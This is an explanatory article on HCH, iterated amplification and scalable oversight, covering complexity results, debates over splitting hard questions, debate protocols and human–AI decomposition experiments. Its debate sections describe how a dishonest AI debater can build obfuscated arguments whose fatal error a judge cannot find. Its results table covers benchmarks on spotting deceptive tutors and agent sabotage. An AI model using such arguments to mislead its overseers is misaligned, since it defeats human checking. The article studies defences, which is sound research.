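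Circular chains of subquestions make the extra solutions possible. If every chain ends, whatever the answers are, the questions are *well-founded* and HCH has only one possible value. The questions at the ends of the chains have fixed answers, which determine the answers to the questions just above them, and so on up. Permutation powering is well-founded because the exponent halves at each step.

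To find out whether White can force a win at chess, H can ask about the position after each possible move and, at checkmate, report the result. This recursion is well-founded only if the players avoid returning to an earlier position. Otherwise, the answer for that position depends on itself, and any value would be consistent, although the right one is a draw. The shortest path task in the 2018 experiments was circular in a similar way.

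Christiano accepted the reader's objection. He replied that specifying H does not determine what HCH is when the queries aren't well-founded, and that if a bad solution exists, someone has to rule it out. He would not count on a training method "magically finding the answer".

Harth suggests instead defining HCH as the limit of the finite trees, which answers part of the objection. HCH₀ has one definite value, which determines HCH₁, and so on, so each finite depth has only one solution. A virus that exists only because every copy of H got it from another copy therefore cannot arise.

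But the limit may not exist. If H always reverses the machine's answer, HCH₀ answers yes, HCH₁ no, HCH₂ yes, and so on forever. The finite definition makes HCH precise, but a tree can still produce a bad answer that spreads. If someone at depth 40 comes across a false argument so persuasive that everyone who reads it passes it on, every deeper tree may contain it, and then so would the limit. Actual training also doesn't compute the limit. It starts from a model with random settings, and the model's answers to unfamiliar questions depend on how it generalises.

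### Longer exchanges and pointers

In the version described so far, a helper receives one written question and returns one written answer. Many writers now call this *weak HCH*. Its main limitation is that each question and answer has to be short enough for one person to read. Ought gives the example of sorting a list of a million items, where the question itself is too long for the person at the top to read.

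One of the two things *Strong HCH* adds is the pointer, a label that stands for a piece of data. A person can open a pointer to see the data or pass it on unopened. Ought describes someone summarising a book who sees its first few sentences and a pointer to the rest. She can give the pointer to a helper without reading further, and the helper can do the same.

Strong HCH also lets a person send a helper follow-up messages, whereas in weak HCH the exchange ends when the helper answers. Pointers in strong HCH can stand for helpers too. Each reply comes with a new pointer to the helper as he is after replying, while the old pointer still leads to the helper as he was before. The person can return to the earlier state and try a different question, as often as she likes, or give someone else a pointer to the helper.

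No real person can go back to an earlier state of mind. Ought works around this by having different people answer different messages, each relying on notes in a shared workspace. Software can save and restore a model's state exactly, so this part of strong HCH is easier to approximate with models than with people.

### Which problems the tree could solve

The two versions differ sharply in theoretical power. Complexity theory classifies problems by how the time or memory needed to solve them grows with the length of the input. Hubinger replaces the human with an algorithm, H, that can solve any problem in P but nothing harder. P is the class of problems solvable in time that grows as a polynomial of the input's length, such as its square or cube. H can consult the model freely, and the model can be arbitrarily powerful. A training method *accesses* a class if, for every problem in it, H has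 a strategy under which a model with the best possible training score always answers correctly.

| What the model learns to copy | Class it accesses | Meaning of the class |
|---|---|---|
| H alone | P | Solvable in polynomial time |
| Weak HCH | EXP | Solvable in exponential time |
| Strong HCH | R | Solvable by some program that always finishes |

Hubinger first proved that weak HCH accesses PSPACE, the problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. His follow-up post, *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, corrected the result to EXP and showed that two related methods also reach EXP, including one that rewards the model for answers H approves of. The results for HCH are lower bounds, so each version may be able to solve harder problems too.

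In the proof for weak HCH, people trace the steps of a long computation, each seeing only a small part of it. The computation runs on a simple computer that moves along a tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time, and stops within an exponential number of steps. H's strategy is as follows.

1. To find the computer's final answer, H asks what state it is in at the last possible step.
2. To find its state at step *i*, and the symbol in front of it, H asks for both at step *i* − 1, asks what symbols lay on either side, and applies the computer's rule.
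3. To find a symbol further along the tape at step *i*, H works out which way the computer has just moved and asks about the corresponding place at step *i* − 1.
4. At step 0, H reads the answer off the original input.

This works because a huge number can be written in few digits. In a computation of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps, a question can identify any step with only 1,000 binary digits. If the computation runs much longer than exponential time, even the step number becomes too long to fit in a message. Strong HCH removes that limit because H can store the tape behind pointers and look only at the part next to the current position.

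This strategy needs a chain of questions as long as the computation, because each step refers to the one before it. Tracing 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps therefore takes a tree 2¹⁰⁰⁰ levels deep, but perfect distillation adds only one level per round. A tree of depth 99 could follow the strategy for only 99 steps.

Shallower trees do better with problems that branch. The standard example in PSPACE is deciding whether a logical formula is true when its variables are governed alternately by "there is" and "for every". H asks one helper about the formula with its first variable set to true and another about it with that variable set to false, then combines the replies. A formula with 99 variables needs a tree of depth 99. Trees whose depth grows polynomially with the length of the question can solve exactly the problems in PSPACE, so PSPACE, Hubinger's original class, may be the better guide to a process with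 a realistic number of rounds.

These results don't show that a group of people could solve such problems in practice. Sorting is in P, but no person can sort a trillion numbers. The proofs also assume that H follows a mechanical procedure without error, which is very different from designing a transit system. Hubinger regards the proofs as something like analogies that suggest how powerful each proposal is in theory.

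They also raise a difficulty for the scheme. Some problems in EXP provably take more than polynomial time, so no machine that people could build would solve large cases of them. A real model can therefore never match HCH, and an argument that HCH is safe doesn't automatically apply to a model that falls short of it. Hubinger has broadly accepted this argument, but he doesn't think it has to be bad news, as long as people can find guarantees that also hold for imperfect models.

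### What amplification cannot reach

Christiano's terms, from October 2016, describe a process that involves real people rather than algorithms standing in for them. He calls any rule for turning inputs into outputs a *policy*. Capability amplification, his early name for the core of the scheme, turns a policy A into a better policy A⁺ within a time limit. In his example, A cannot say whether salt or sugar dissolves better in water. A person asks A how to measure solubility, then how much of each substance dissolves in a litre, and gets 360 grams for salt and 2 kilograms for sugar. She can then conclude that sugar dissolves better, which A could not do alone.

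He writes A ⪰ B if people would be at least as happy with A as with B in any situation likely to arise. A policy C is *reachable* from A if A⁺ ⪰ C, or if some policy B is reachable from A and C is reachable from B. B may be worse than A⁺, which allows for imperfect distillation. The process starts from the empty policy ∅, which does nothing, so ∅⁺ is whatever people can do without help. Ideally, every policy would be reachable from ∅.

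An *obstruction* divides all policies into a lower group and an upper group, such that amplifying a policy from the lower group never gives a result as good as any policy in the upper group. If some policies are unreachable, there must be an obstruction, with every reachable policy in the lower group and the rest in the upper group. If amplification could get from the lower group to the upper one, the policy it got to would be reachable too.

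Christiano's example of an obstruction is a person whose brain encodes a random function *f*. Given any string of 0s and 1s, *f* returns a single 0 or 1. The only way to learn the value of *f* for a string is to read her the string, one bit a second, and ask.

Suppose each round of amplification lasts N seconds, and let the lower group contain every policy that depends on *f* only for strings of up to N bits. Nobody has time in one round to read her a longer string. If the current policy is in the lower group, its copies can't supply the values for longer strings either, so the amplified policy is also in the lower group and the next round has the same limit. If a round lasts a day, N is 86,400, and no number of rounds or helpers will reveal *f* for a string of 86,401 bits. Splitting the string doesn't help, because a random function's value on a long string is unrelated to its values on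 the parts.

Real people may contain information like this. Christiano suggested that learning what somebody values could take far longer than a day, however clever the questioner. He didn't think this obstruction was important, even if it was real, because a system with a basic grasp of what people want could stay under human control and learn the rest over time. Until then, it would have to be very cautious or risk doing something terrible. He was more interested in concepts slightly too complicated for any one copy to understand.

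### Three uses of HCH

Much of the confusion about HCH comes from using it for several purposes. In the complexity results, HCH is a model of computation with an idealised H. These results apply to real people only if those people can find the right strategy and follow it reliably.

Christiano was first interested in considered judgement, meaning what a person would conclude if she could first resolve every related question. Nobody has to build anything to use the idea this way, but the answer must be well defined and the person must be capable enough for reflection to improve her views. Christiano admits in *Implementing our considered judgment* that a four-year-old's considered judgement about political economy would probably be no better than a snap reaction. He thinks an adult may be different, because an adult knows to ask how to approach a question and has time to use the answer. If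 no such threshold of ability separates adults from children, HCH may be wiser than the person it is built from and still be wrong. The person must also answer the question she is asked. Someone who cares about the world might reply to a dull question with the most valuable information she has, which could be good judgement but would make HCH bad at answering questions.

HCH can also be a target for training, in which case the details of the learning method matter. Christiano defines versions that a real algorithm could implement. In one, the imitation variant of distillation, a prediction algorithm P predicts what a person would say after consulting P. In another, which corresponds to the reward variant, an algorithm looks for the output that a person would rate highest after consulting that algorithm. Asking P to predict HCH itself would generally give better answers than either version,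 but is harder to implement.

The choice of practice questions also matters, as it did in the 2018 experiments. In his earlier essay, Christiano considers a predictor trained on random strings of text, nearly all of which are meaningless. It could be right 99.999% of the time and still be wrong on every question that makes sense. He proposes having the predictor generate practice questions like the ones it has to answer in use.

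Even with perfect training, these versions can be no more capable than the underlying algorithm. Christiano's intuition was that the reward version could probably match its algorithm's full ability, but that the imitation version probably could not. He also thought that the more cautious a person is about which answers she accepts, the more likely the system is to reflect her interests, but the less it will be able to do.

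## Can hard questions be split into pieces that limited helpers can answer?

Iterated amplification improves a model only if a person working with several copies of it answers better than one copy does alone. Christiano and colleagues call this the key assumption behind the scheme. It has to hold for every model X that training passes through:

Amplify^H(X) ≻ X

Here ≻ means that people would be happier with the system on the left. The margin can be small, but the condition has to hold for weak models, models about as capable as the person, and much more capable ones, because each round starts from the result of the last.

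Even then, the scheme may not get very far if the gains dwindle from round to round. If each round makes the answers 10% better on some scale, they are about 17 times as good after 30 rounds. If the gain instead halves every round, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, the copies still help each time, but the answers never get more than about 21% better than at the start.

Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a similar point in *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* (2018). He imagines a network that plays Go and finds somewhat better moves the longer it runs. Developers could train a second network to jump straight to the state the first one reaches after 100 steps, run the second network for longer, and repeat. But if the original network would eventually stop improving, this procedure would stop at the same point, because nothing in it measures who wins. Yudkowsky concludes that amplification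 works only if the starting system could become very smart given unlimited time. Christiano agreed that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for as long as they like. He didn't consider this a strong objection, because he expects people to converge eventually on good enough answers to the questions they face, even if each person has only a short time.

Much of the argument is about people rather than AI models because perfect training leads to HCH, and if no tree of people could answer a question well, the trained model would have nothing good to copy. As Yudkowsky understood the plan, each person would work for about a day, because developers could not collect enough training examples if each one took a month.

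### Why copies might be easier to organise than people

Christiano and colleagues compare the problem to organising a team of people so that it outperforms its individual members. They expect copies of a model to be easier to organise, partly because the collaboration doesn't have to be efficient. If ten copies working together do 10% better than one, the model can still learn from the difference, whereas a company that hired ten people to do 10% more than one person would soon go out of business.

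Many tasks are hard to do in parallel, which is a serious obstacle for a team of people but not for the copies, because they can work one after another. Developers also train every copy only to solve the problem it receives, so nobody has to manage office politics or conflicting preferences. Human organisations have these difficulties and still often do much better than individuals.

In 2016, Christiano described an even simpler arrangement, in which one copy writes a hint and a second copy reads it and then answers the question. The pair has twice as long to think as one copy, and it shouldn't be hard to write a hint that is better than no hint.

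That argument is good for the first round of amplification but weaker for the thirtieth, when the second copy may already know anything the first would put in a hint. The comparison with organisations also supports less than it seems to. An engineer in a company has years of training, stays on a project for months, and talks to colleagues every day, while a member of the tree gets a short question and a day to answer it. Successful companies show that people can combine large pieces of work, but amplification may need the pieces to be small.

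### A textbook that nobody understands

Christiano himself proposed one of the hardest cases. Suppose the goal is to write a very good textbook on general relativity, each person works for only one day, and none of them has ever encountered calculus. Normally, at least one person writing the book would understand the theory, but it may be impossible to teach it in a day to someone new to calculus. The tree would then have to produce the textbook without any of its members understanding the subject. The understanding would be spread over many people, who would still have to write individual sentences that explain the theory correctly. Christiano thought this sounded hard, and that the usual ways of working together mostly don't address it.

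Yudkowsky's example has the same structure. His helpers start out knowing only arithmetic, can learn algebra by the end of the day, and then stop. He asks how a system of these helpers could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks that was already out of fashion by 2018.

To see what they would have to invent, let *f*(*θ*) be a network's error when its parameters are *θ*. A small change *d* in the parameters changes the error roughly as follows:

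*f*(*θ* + *d*) ≈ *f*(*θ*) + *g*ᵀ*d* + ½ *d*ᵀ*Bd*

Here *g* lists the slopes of the error in each direction, and *B*, the Hessian, is a table of how those slopes change. The best step *d* solves *Bd* = −*g*. But a network with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries, which is far too many to work with. Hessian-free optimisation finds a good step without ever writing the table down. It only needs the product of *B* with some direction *v*, which it can get by comparing the slopes at two nearby points:

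*Bv* ≈ (*g*(*θ* + *εv*) − *g*(*θ*)) / *ε*, for a small number *ε*

Somebody who knows calculus well can follow this in an afternoon. People can picture a second derivative as acceleration, but Yudkowsky chose Hessian-free optimisation because he could think of no similar everyday comparison that would let someone use it in an engineering design. Even if there were one, a person who didn't understand calculus would be very unlikely to think of it.

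Yudkowsky also wanted to know how the helpers could succeed without acting as the parts of a computer, running an AI program that invents the method for them. They could do this in principle, because a tree of people can carry out an enormous range of computations if each member follows a simple rule, as the proof about weak HCH shows. But their own understanding would then contribute nothing, and it would be unclear why their good intentions should carry over to the result, which is a separate objection to the scheme.

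### Why concepts are harder to divide than facts

Dividing up work is easy when each person can pass on the result in a short message. In the earlier question about salt and sugar, the person comparing the two numbers doesn't need to know how anybody got them. Calculus can't be passed on this way, because people need to know it to understand the other messages. If learning it takes 200 hours, and 25 people each spend eight hours on a different lesson, each person knows only one lesson and nobody has learned calculus.

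Each person can instead leave notes for the next, who then has to read them. If catching up takes six hours of an eight-hour day, two hours remain for new work, and that work adds to what the next person has to read. Progress stops once catching up takes the whole day. Better notes delay this but may not prevent it.

In an online exchange with Christiano, one critic imagined a series of scientists who each spend a week learning everything done so far and then vanish before adding anything. Another participant pointed out that human knowledge already has this problem, because people die and their successors have to learn everything again. This participant guessed that a week might be enough to catch up and still contribute, but was much less hopeful about 30 minutes. The time limit may therefore matter a great deal. Developers have some control over it, although longer tasks make training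 data more expensive.

Christiano answered that people can divide a concept between them once somebody has written it down formally. To find the derivative of *x*² sin *x*, one helper can look up that the derivative of *x*² is 2*x*, and another that the derivative of sin *x* is cos *x*. A third, who knows the rule for products, combines the results to get 2*x* sin *x* + *x*² cos *x*. None of them has to know what a derivative is. Christiano thought that intuition about calculus is a quick way to reach conclusions that people could reach slowly using the formal rules, and that amplification is well suited to turning slow processes into fast ones. The full tree of questions can be extremely slow, because nobody has to run all of it.

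This is convincing for using calculus, but less so for inventing it. The rule for products is easy to apply, but someone had to think of asking how fast a product changes. Christiano suggested that the tree could find such insights by searching through a very large number of ideas and evaluating each one, which leaves the problem of how to split up the evaluation. A search that large may also turn up ideas that mislead the people who evaluate them.

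Some human skills, such as a radiologist's ability to spot a tumour, may also exist only in a trained brain, where no set of short questions would extract them. Christiano was willing to lose such skills as long as people who had never learned them could work them out again from data. He said it was an open question whether many short-lived people can together hold the knowledge and skills that one long-lived person can, and he asked critics to name specific kinds of knowledge they thought couldn't be divided.

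He gave Yudkowsky a similar reply. He agreed that the difficulties were real, and thought the two of them probably disagreed about how far cognitive work can be decomposed. He thought the obvious way to settle this was to "actually run the experiment". He wanted to find simple, concrete tasks on which their intuitions differed and test those, rather than try to invent Hessian-free optimisation, since developing new algorithms was far beyond the machine learning of 2018.

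### The record of divided human work

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that the outcome is already predictable, because people have been dividing up intellectual work for centuries. He described his argument as a deliberately one-sided statement of his intuitions. In one of his examples, a business owner hires a lawyer to write a contract. The owner knows what the deal should achieve and the lawyer knows the law, so together they have all the knowledge they need. Wentworth still expects that an owner who was also an expert in contracts would usually write a much better contract. He had seen the same thing at technology companies, where a product designer who could program did far better than one who had to work through an engineer. A general solution to this problem would be worth a lot of money, and nobody has found one.

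An engineer replied with a similar experience from design teams of about ten people. Team members had to keep explaining things to each other until everyone's understanding overlapped, because the best solution to a problem with a laser was sometimes to change an algorithm. The engineer expected the same project to collapse if a hundred people each gave it a tenth of the time.

Wentworth didn't think that giving everyone the same goal would fix this. Wei Dai, a longtime participant in these debates, pointed out that theories of how economies are organised and why markets are inefficient depend on people having different interests, so the lesson might not carry over to copies of one model. Wentworth replied that he had worked at start-ups of about 20 people who were basically on the same side but still had plenty of trouble coordinating. Even when people want to help each other, it is hard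 for them to know which details of their own work matter to someone else's.

Rohin Shah, also an alignment researcher, raised a difference that Wentworth found more persuasive. Developers can work out one elaborate procedure for splitting questions and give it to every copy at once, whereas a company has to teach its procedures to each employee. Wentworth accepted this, but said that if the scheme's success depends on such procedures, testing them on people should be a high priority.

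His examples compare two specialists with one person who has both kinds of expertise. In any one round, amplification requires only that several copies do better than a single copy, so his examples are evidence against a stronger claim than it requires. An owner with a lawyer surely writes a better contract than the owner alone.

His argument is stronger on how many questions have to split well. Assembly lines show that some work can be divided, but a hard question may lead to thousands of subquestions, and one that nobody can split may be enough to spoil the answer. If each of 1,000 subquestions has a 99.9% chance of splitting well, independently of the others, the chance that all of them do is 37%. This matters less when the final answer can be right despite a few bad pieces, and how often that is the case also matters for another objection.

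### Arguments with an error that nobody can find

Even when a question splits into pieces that people understand, people may not be able to tell a good split from a bad one. Barnes and Christiano (*Debate update*, 2020) ran into this problem while testing debate, a related method of scalable oversight in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person decides who wins. Debate and amplification both rely on breaking a long argument into steps that a person can check.

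They had hoped that either method could verify any conclusion supported by such an argument, however long, with a person checking only a small part of it. A person can't check everything because, as *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explains, an AI system may reach an answer in a short computation whose human-checkable version would be too long to write out. But when people debated physics problems, Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater could often build what they call an obfuscated argument, one with a fatal error that is very hard to locate.

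In mathematics, for example, quick tests can show that a whole number is composite, meaning that it is the product of two smaller whole numbers, without finding those factors. If 91 were prime, dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 would leave a remainder of 1. It leaves 64, so 91 must be composite, but the test doesn't reveal that it is 7 × 13. More reliable tests based on similar ideas work on numbers with hundreds of digits, for which nobody knows a practical way to find the factors.

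Suppose a dishonest debater claims that such a number *n* is prime. The debater divides the possible factors up to the square root of *n* into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. If *n* is the product of two large primes, exactly one of these claims is false. The honest debater has run the test and knows there is an error, but can't say where it is. If the judge picks a range at random, the dishonest debater splits it into ten smaller ranges and makes the same claim about each. After six rounds, the chance that the judge has picked the range containing the factor every time is one in a million, and the ranges are still far too large to search.

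Someone arguing for almost any false claim F can do the same. They choose another claim, A, that is as likely to be true as false, and assert both A and "if A, then F". If A is false, the first statement is wrong. If A is true, the second is wrong, because it leads from something true to something false. So exactly one statement is wrong, and nobody can say which without knowing whether A is true. They can then defend each statement with a new pair. The 20th level has about a million statements, and only one of them is false.

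Barnes and Christiano don't expect the example with factors to fool anyone in practice, because a judge could learn that searching for factors is much harder than running the test. The physics arguments worried them more because they looked like honest arguments, which can also be long and depend on every step. Any step the judge checks will be right in the honest argument and almost always right in the dishonest one. In both cases, the opposing debater says that there must be an error somewhere but can't point to it.

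The trouble is closely related to the textbook problem. An expert often uses concepts built up over years of experience to recognize that a conclusion is wrong. A layperson can't follow that reasoning, so the debate takes place in smaller steps, where those concepts may not help find the mistake. Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust an argument only if it is small enough for them to find a single error, or robust enough to be right unless it has many errors. They believe that many important decisions can't be justified by either kind of argument.

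### When nobody is trying to deceive

Barnes and Christiano describe this problem as an important limitation for both debate and amplification, even though amplification has no dishonest debater and the human who chooses how to split the question wants the right answer.

Suppose H wants to know whether *n* is prime but doesn't know the quick tests. H splits the possible factors into ten ranges and asks ten copies of X to check one range each. If exactly one range contains a factor, and it is equally likely to be any of the ten, each copy can truthfully reply that its own range probably doesn't contain one, with a 90% chance of being right. H sees ten replies of "probably not" and wrongly concludes that *n* is prime.

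Taking the uncertainty into account doesn't help H much. Multiplying ten 90% probabilities gives a 35% chance that *n* is prime, when the right answer is zero. The ten replies aren't independent, since exactly one of the ranges must contain a factor, but a copy given only its own range can't report this to H. X might even have answered correctly that *n* is composite if H had asked it directly. Training X on H's conclusion would then replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

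HCH would get this question right, because an unlimited tree could keep splitting the ranges until each contained a single number, and then divide. The problem comes from the gap between HCH and any model that developers could train. A reply in the comments on Barnes and Christiano's post describes the amplification version of an obfuscated argument as a split that includes questions the model can't answer. People can't always tell such a tree from one that reaches the right answer unless they unpack the whole tree.

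So amplification can fail when X can't reliably answer the subquestions, the conclusion depends on every answer, and the errors are too rare for spot checks to catch. An honest human will create this situation only by accident, and can sometimes avoid it by splitting the question differently, here by asking for a primality test. The risk is probably greater in the reward variant if developers also let the model choose the subquestions. Training would then favour splits that lead to answers people approve of, and some of those splits may be obfuscated, even without any intent to mislead.

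### Making the other side find the error

The most developed reply so far is a new set of rules for debate, which researchers from Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute first presented in June 2025. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the two AI systems different jobs. The prover breaks a claim into subclaims, and the estimator only has to estimate how likely each is to be true. The debate goes roughly as follows.

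1. The prover states whether the original claim is true, and the estimator gives a probability *p* that it is.
2. The prover says whether *p* is too low, too high or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on each other.
4. Software uses these probabilities to draw a random set of true and false subclaims, and works out whether the claim would then be true (*z* = 1) or false (*z* = 0). The prover earns a reward proportional to *a*(*z* − *p*), where *a* is 1 if the prover said that *p* was too low, −1 if too high, and 0 if about right. The estimator loses the same amount.
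5. The prover chooses one of the subclaims to examine, and its probability becomes the new *p*. They repeat the process from step 2 until the last round, where a person's judgement determines *z*.

The prover also gets a reward at the start if an answer drawn at random using the estimator's first probability matches the prover's answer. The rewards grow each round, so catching the estimator late in the debate makes up for earlier losses.

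In the earlier example, a prover falsely claims that *n* is prime. The estimator has run the test, so it gives this claim a probability of zero. When the prover divides the possible factors into ten ranges, the estimator replies that exactly one of them contains a factor and that each is equally likely to be the one. This is consistent with its first answer, so the prover gains nothing. The prover can then pick a range and dispute the 90% chance that it contains no factor, but without knowing where the factor is, the prover gains nothing on average from this either. Under the older rules, the honest side lost unless it could find the error. Here the prover has to show that the estimator's probabilities are wrong, so an error that neither side can find no longer helps the prover.

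Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can always match a dishonest prover on average without needing vastly more computation. The estimator can do this without knowing the truth about every subclaim, because its probabilities only have to be good enough that the prover can't tell them from the truth.

An honest prover can win too, but only with an argument that is *stable*. Suppose each subanswer has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong. The argument is stable with parameter *ρ* if the chance that such errors change the conclusion is never more than *ρε*. A small *ρ* means that the conclusion doesn't depend much on any particular subanswer.

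For example, suppose that eight of twelve studies find that a drug works, and the claim is that most of the twelve do. Two of the eight would have to be wrong to leave a tie and make the claim false. In the worst case, two of the eight, chosen at random, are always wrong. Each is then wrong a quarter of the time, but the claim fails every time, so *ρ* is 4. If the claim is that all ten steps in a proof are correct, one wrong step is enough to make it false. If one step, chosen at random, is always wrong, each step is wrong only a tenth of the time but the claim still fails every time, so *ρ* is 10, the number of steps.

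The protocol needs this condition because a dishonest estimator could exploit a fragile argument. Given ten correct steps, it could claim that exactly one is wrong and give each a 90% probability of being correct. The argument would then appear to fail, although each probability is off by only 10 percentage points, and the honest prover would gain little by disputing any one of them. An honest estimator gives the same probabilities for the ten ranges. The protocol can't distinguish a true argument of this kind from a false one, so it rejects both. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this safer than accepting both. Bad arguments lose whether or not they are stable, so stability is needed only for good arguments to win.

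Stability also affects how much training is needed. With *q* subclaims in each round and *d* rounds, a debater who picks subclaims at random needs about *q*ᵈ debates to catch one error. Prover-estimator debate needs on the order of *ρ*ᵈ debates to get a useful signal. For the twelve studies and six rounds, that is about 4,000 debates instead of 3 million. But the upper bound on the estimator's computation contains a factor of 2^(3*q*), which is about 69 billion for twelve subclaims. The actual computation may be smaller, but the guarantee is practical only for splits into very few pieces.

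The main theorem in an earlier version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, and three of the authors found and corrected the error. The result holds on average over many questions, not for each one, and the paper contains no experiments that train AI systems with these rules.

How much it helps depends on how many important questions have stable arguments. Arguments that rest on a lot of independent evidence, as in much of empirical science, are often stable, but mathematical proofs usually aren't. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove the mathematical parts in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check, and debate the rest.

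Iterated amplification can't adopt the result directly, because it has no estimator with an incentive to catch the prover's mistakes. H could still learn from it to prefer splits whose conclusions still hold if a few answers are wrong, and to ask how those answers depend on each other. Neither would help with the relativity textbook. The theorem applies only to questions that already break down into pieces a person can judge, and a concept that takes longer than a day to learn may not break down that way.

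## What have tests of decomposition with people and language models found?

Christiano wanted to settle the disagreement about decomposition by running experiments on simple tasks. Each experiment so far covers only part of the training loop. The most recent ones partly reverse the roles, with a model splitting the question and people answering the parts where the model has low confidence. How much an experiment reveals about the scheme therefore depends on who split the question, who answered the parts, and whether the researchers trained a model on the result.

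### Early experiments, 2018–2023

Ought began with people alone. In the design that Ought describes, each worker has 15 minutes, and the simplest way to use several workers is a relay. Each one sees the problem *x*, the number of turns left and the previous worker's partial answer, and returns a better one. With three workers, the final answer is

H(*x*, 0, H(*x*, 1, H(*x*, 2, "init")))

The innermost H is the first worker, who starts from a blank page with two turns still to come.

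Ought tried a version of this with programmers. Each spent up to ten minutes on a mathematical puzzle that called for a short program, then handed the code and some notes to the next. The programmers didn't split the puzzle into subquestions, and Ought didn't train a model on the results. Relay programming like this tests whether notes can replace memory, and so whether short-lived helpers can overcome the difficulty of catching up that was raised in the earlier arguments.

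A second Ought experiment was closer to decomposition. It used short arguments, already divided into steps, for claims about film reviews. Each participant judged one step without seeing the review or the rest of the argument. Together, the participants caught some of the invalid arguments, because an argument for a false claim often contained an implausible step. But they disagreed a lot about which steps were valid, which made the method brittle even for arguments of a few steps. Here too, people did all the work and no model learned from it.

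Ought had anticipated this problem. The more people a task passes through, the more likely it is that one of them makes a mistake, so a workable scheme has to increase reliability along with ability. Ought proposed leaving every piece of work open to revision. When somebody corrects a subanswer, the software marks the answers that depend on it as out of date, and other workers revise them. Ought also proposed letting workers inspect the whole tree of questions for mistakes that nobody can see from one place in it, but noticed that this second idea may be circular. No worker can read the whole tree, so workers would have to check it in small pieces, and they may not be able to do that until they can already solve hard problems in small pieces.

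The closest early example of training on decomposed human feedback is OpenAI's *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021). A program cut each book into passages. A version of the language model GPT-3 summarised each passage, then summarised groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the book. OpenAI trained the model on summaries people wrote and on their choices between pairs of the model's summaries. Someone judging a higher-level summary could compare it with the summaries it was based on instead of reading the book.

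Wu and colleagues then had people read 40 recent books and rate the model's summaries of them. Summaries written by people averaged about 6 out of 7. The best model earned a 6 only 5% of the time and a 5 another 15% of the time. Many of its summaries read more like lists of events than coherent accounts. The experiment showed that people can train a model on a task too long for them to check directly, but it left out two parts of iterated amplification. First, a fixed program split up the task, which is much easier to do for a book than for a question about public transport. Second, OpenAI did not train the model to summarise a book in one step, so it still had to work through the whole tree for each new book.

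Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) tested decomposition with language models alone in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*. They wanted to know whether a model's written reasoning actually leads to its answer. A model that reasons and answers in one go may choose the answer first and write the reasoning to fit. In their factored version, the model splits the question, answers each subquestion without seeing the others, and then combines the results. They cut the reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it, and checked whether the final answer changed. It changed more often in the factored version, so the answer depended more on the written steps. The factored version was somewhat less accurate than ordinary step-by-step reasoning. They didn't train a model on the answers, but the finding matters for iterated amplification because checking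 subanswers is only useful if the conclusion depends on them.

### A model splits the question and people fill the gaps

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested a method they call subtask delegation in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, split each question into subtasks, answered them all, and rated its confidence in each answer from 0 to 1. A participant had to answer any subtask where the model's confidence was below 0.8, and could override its other answers. GPT-5-mini then combined the answers into a final one. The participants had experience evaluating AI output but no expertise in the subjects. They could search the web and consult other AI tools, as long as they didn't rely entirely on those tools. Xu and colleagues did not train a model on the results.

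To find questions on which GPT-5-mini most needed help, Xu and colleagues took the 10% of each collection on which it was least confident, or 20% for one collection of reasoning puzzles, for a total of 191. They used 69 of these to tune a separate procedure for choosing between human and AI answers, and reported results for the other 122. The human scores below use the majority answer of several participants.

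| Collection | Task | Questions | People alone | With delegation | GPT-5-mini alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Search | Look up and connect facts | 20 | 45.0% | 55.0% | 30.0% |
| QuALITY | Understand a long story | 16 | 37.5% | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard academic questions | 11 | 0% | 18.2% | 0% |
| BIG-Bench | Reasoning puzzles | 46 | 28.3% | 26.1% | 26.1% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 12 | 50.0% | 8.3% | 33.3% |
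| Hidden Agenda | Spot a deceptive tutor | 7 | 57.1% | 0% | 85.7% |
| SHADE-Arena | Spot sabotage by an AI agent | 6 | 16.7% | 0% | 83.3% |
| Web of Lies | Spot an assistant defending false answers | 4 | 100% | 0% | 75.0% |
| All | | 122 | 35.2% | 29.5% | 37.7% |

Delegation raised accuracy by 10 percentage points on FACTS Search, 25 on QuALITY and 18 on Humanity's Last Exam. Each benchmark had few questions, so these gains amount to two, four and two more correct answers respectively. Losses on the other benchmarks were larger, so the total number of correct answers fell from 43 to 36.

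The most encouraging results came from FACTS Search, where people and GPT-5-mini together did better than either did alone. A typical task is to identify a person who took up a post in the same year as two other events. The task is easy to divide because each date can be looked up separately. GPT-5-mini divided these questions into about five subtasks on average and sent nearly half of them to people, who could search for the missing facts. Delegation also did better than either people or the model alone on Humanity's Last Exam, with correct answers to a question about a note in a Scarlatti sonata and another about textiles. But in both collections, the researchers had picked the questions on which GPT-5-mini was least confident, which left unusual room for improvement. Across all the FACTS Search test questions, GPT-5-mini scored 86.7% alone and people scored 69.4%.

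The 25-point gain on QuALITY seems to measure how much better GPT-5-mini was than people at finding details in a long story. GPT-5-mini split each question into about seven subtasks, but it was confident of its answers to nearly all of them and sent only 0.5% to a person. It also wrote the final answer, and the result was 62.5%, exactly what it scored without any splitting. The gain is therefore weak evidence for Xu and colleagues' suggestion that the splitting itself helped by directing attention to the relevant passages.

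On GPQA Diamond, delegation produced one correct answer out of twelve, to a chemistry problem that came with its steps already in order. The other problems required combining several expert constraints at once, such as a molecule's symmetry and the evidence about its structure. On some of them, GPT-5-mini answered every subtask with at least 90% confidence, asked for no help, and still reached the wrong conclusion. The 50% score for people alone may be somewhat too high, because the correct option always came first in this collection and participants chose the first option more often here than in other collections. The order of the options can't explain why delegation also did worse than GPT-5-mini alone.

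### A split that leaves out the question

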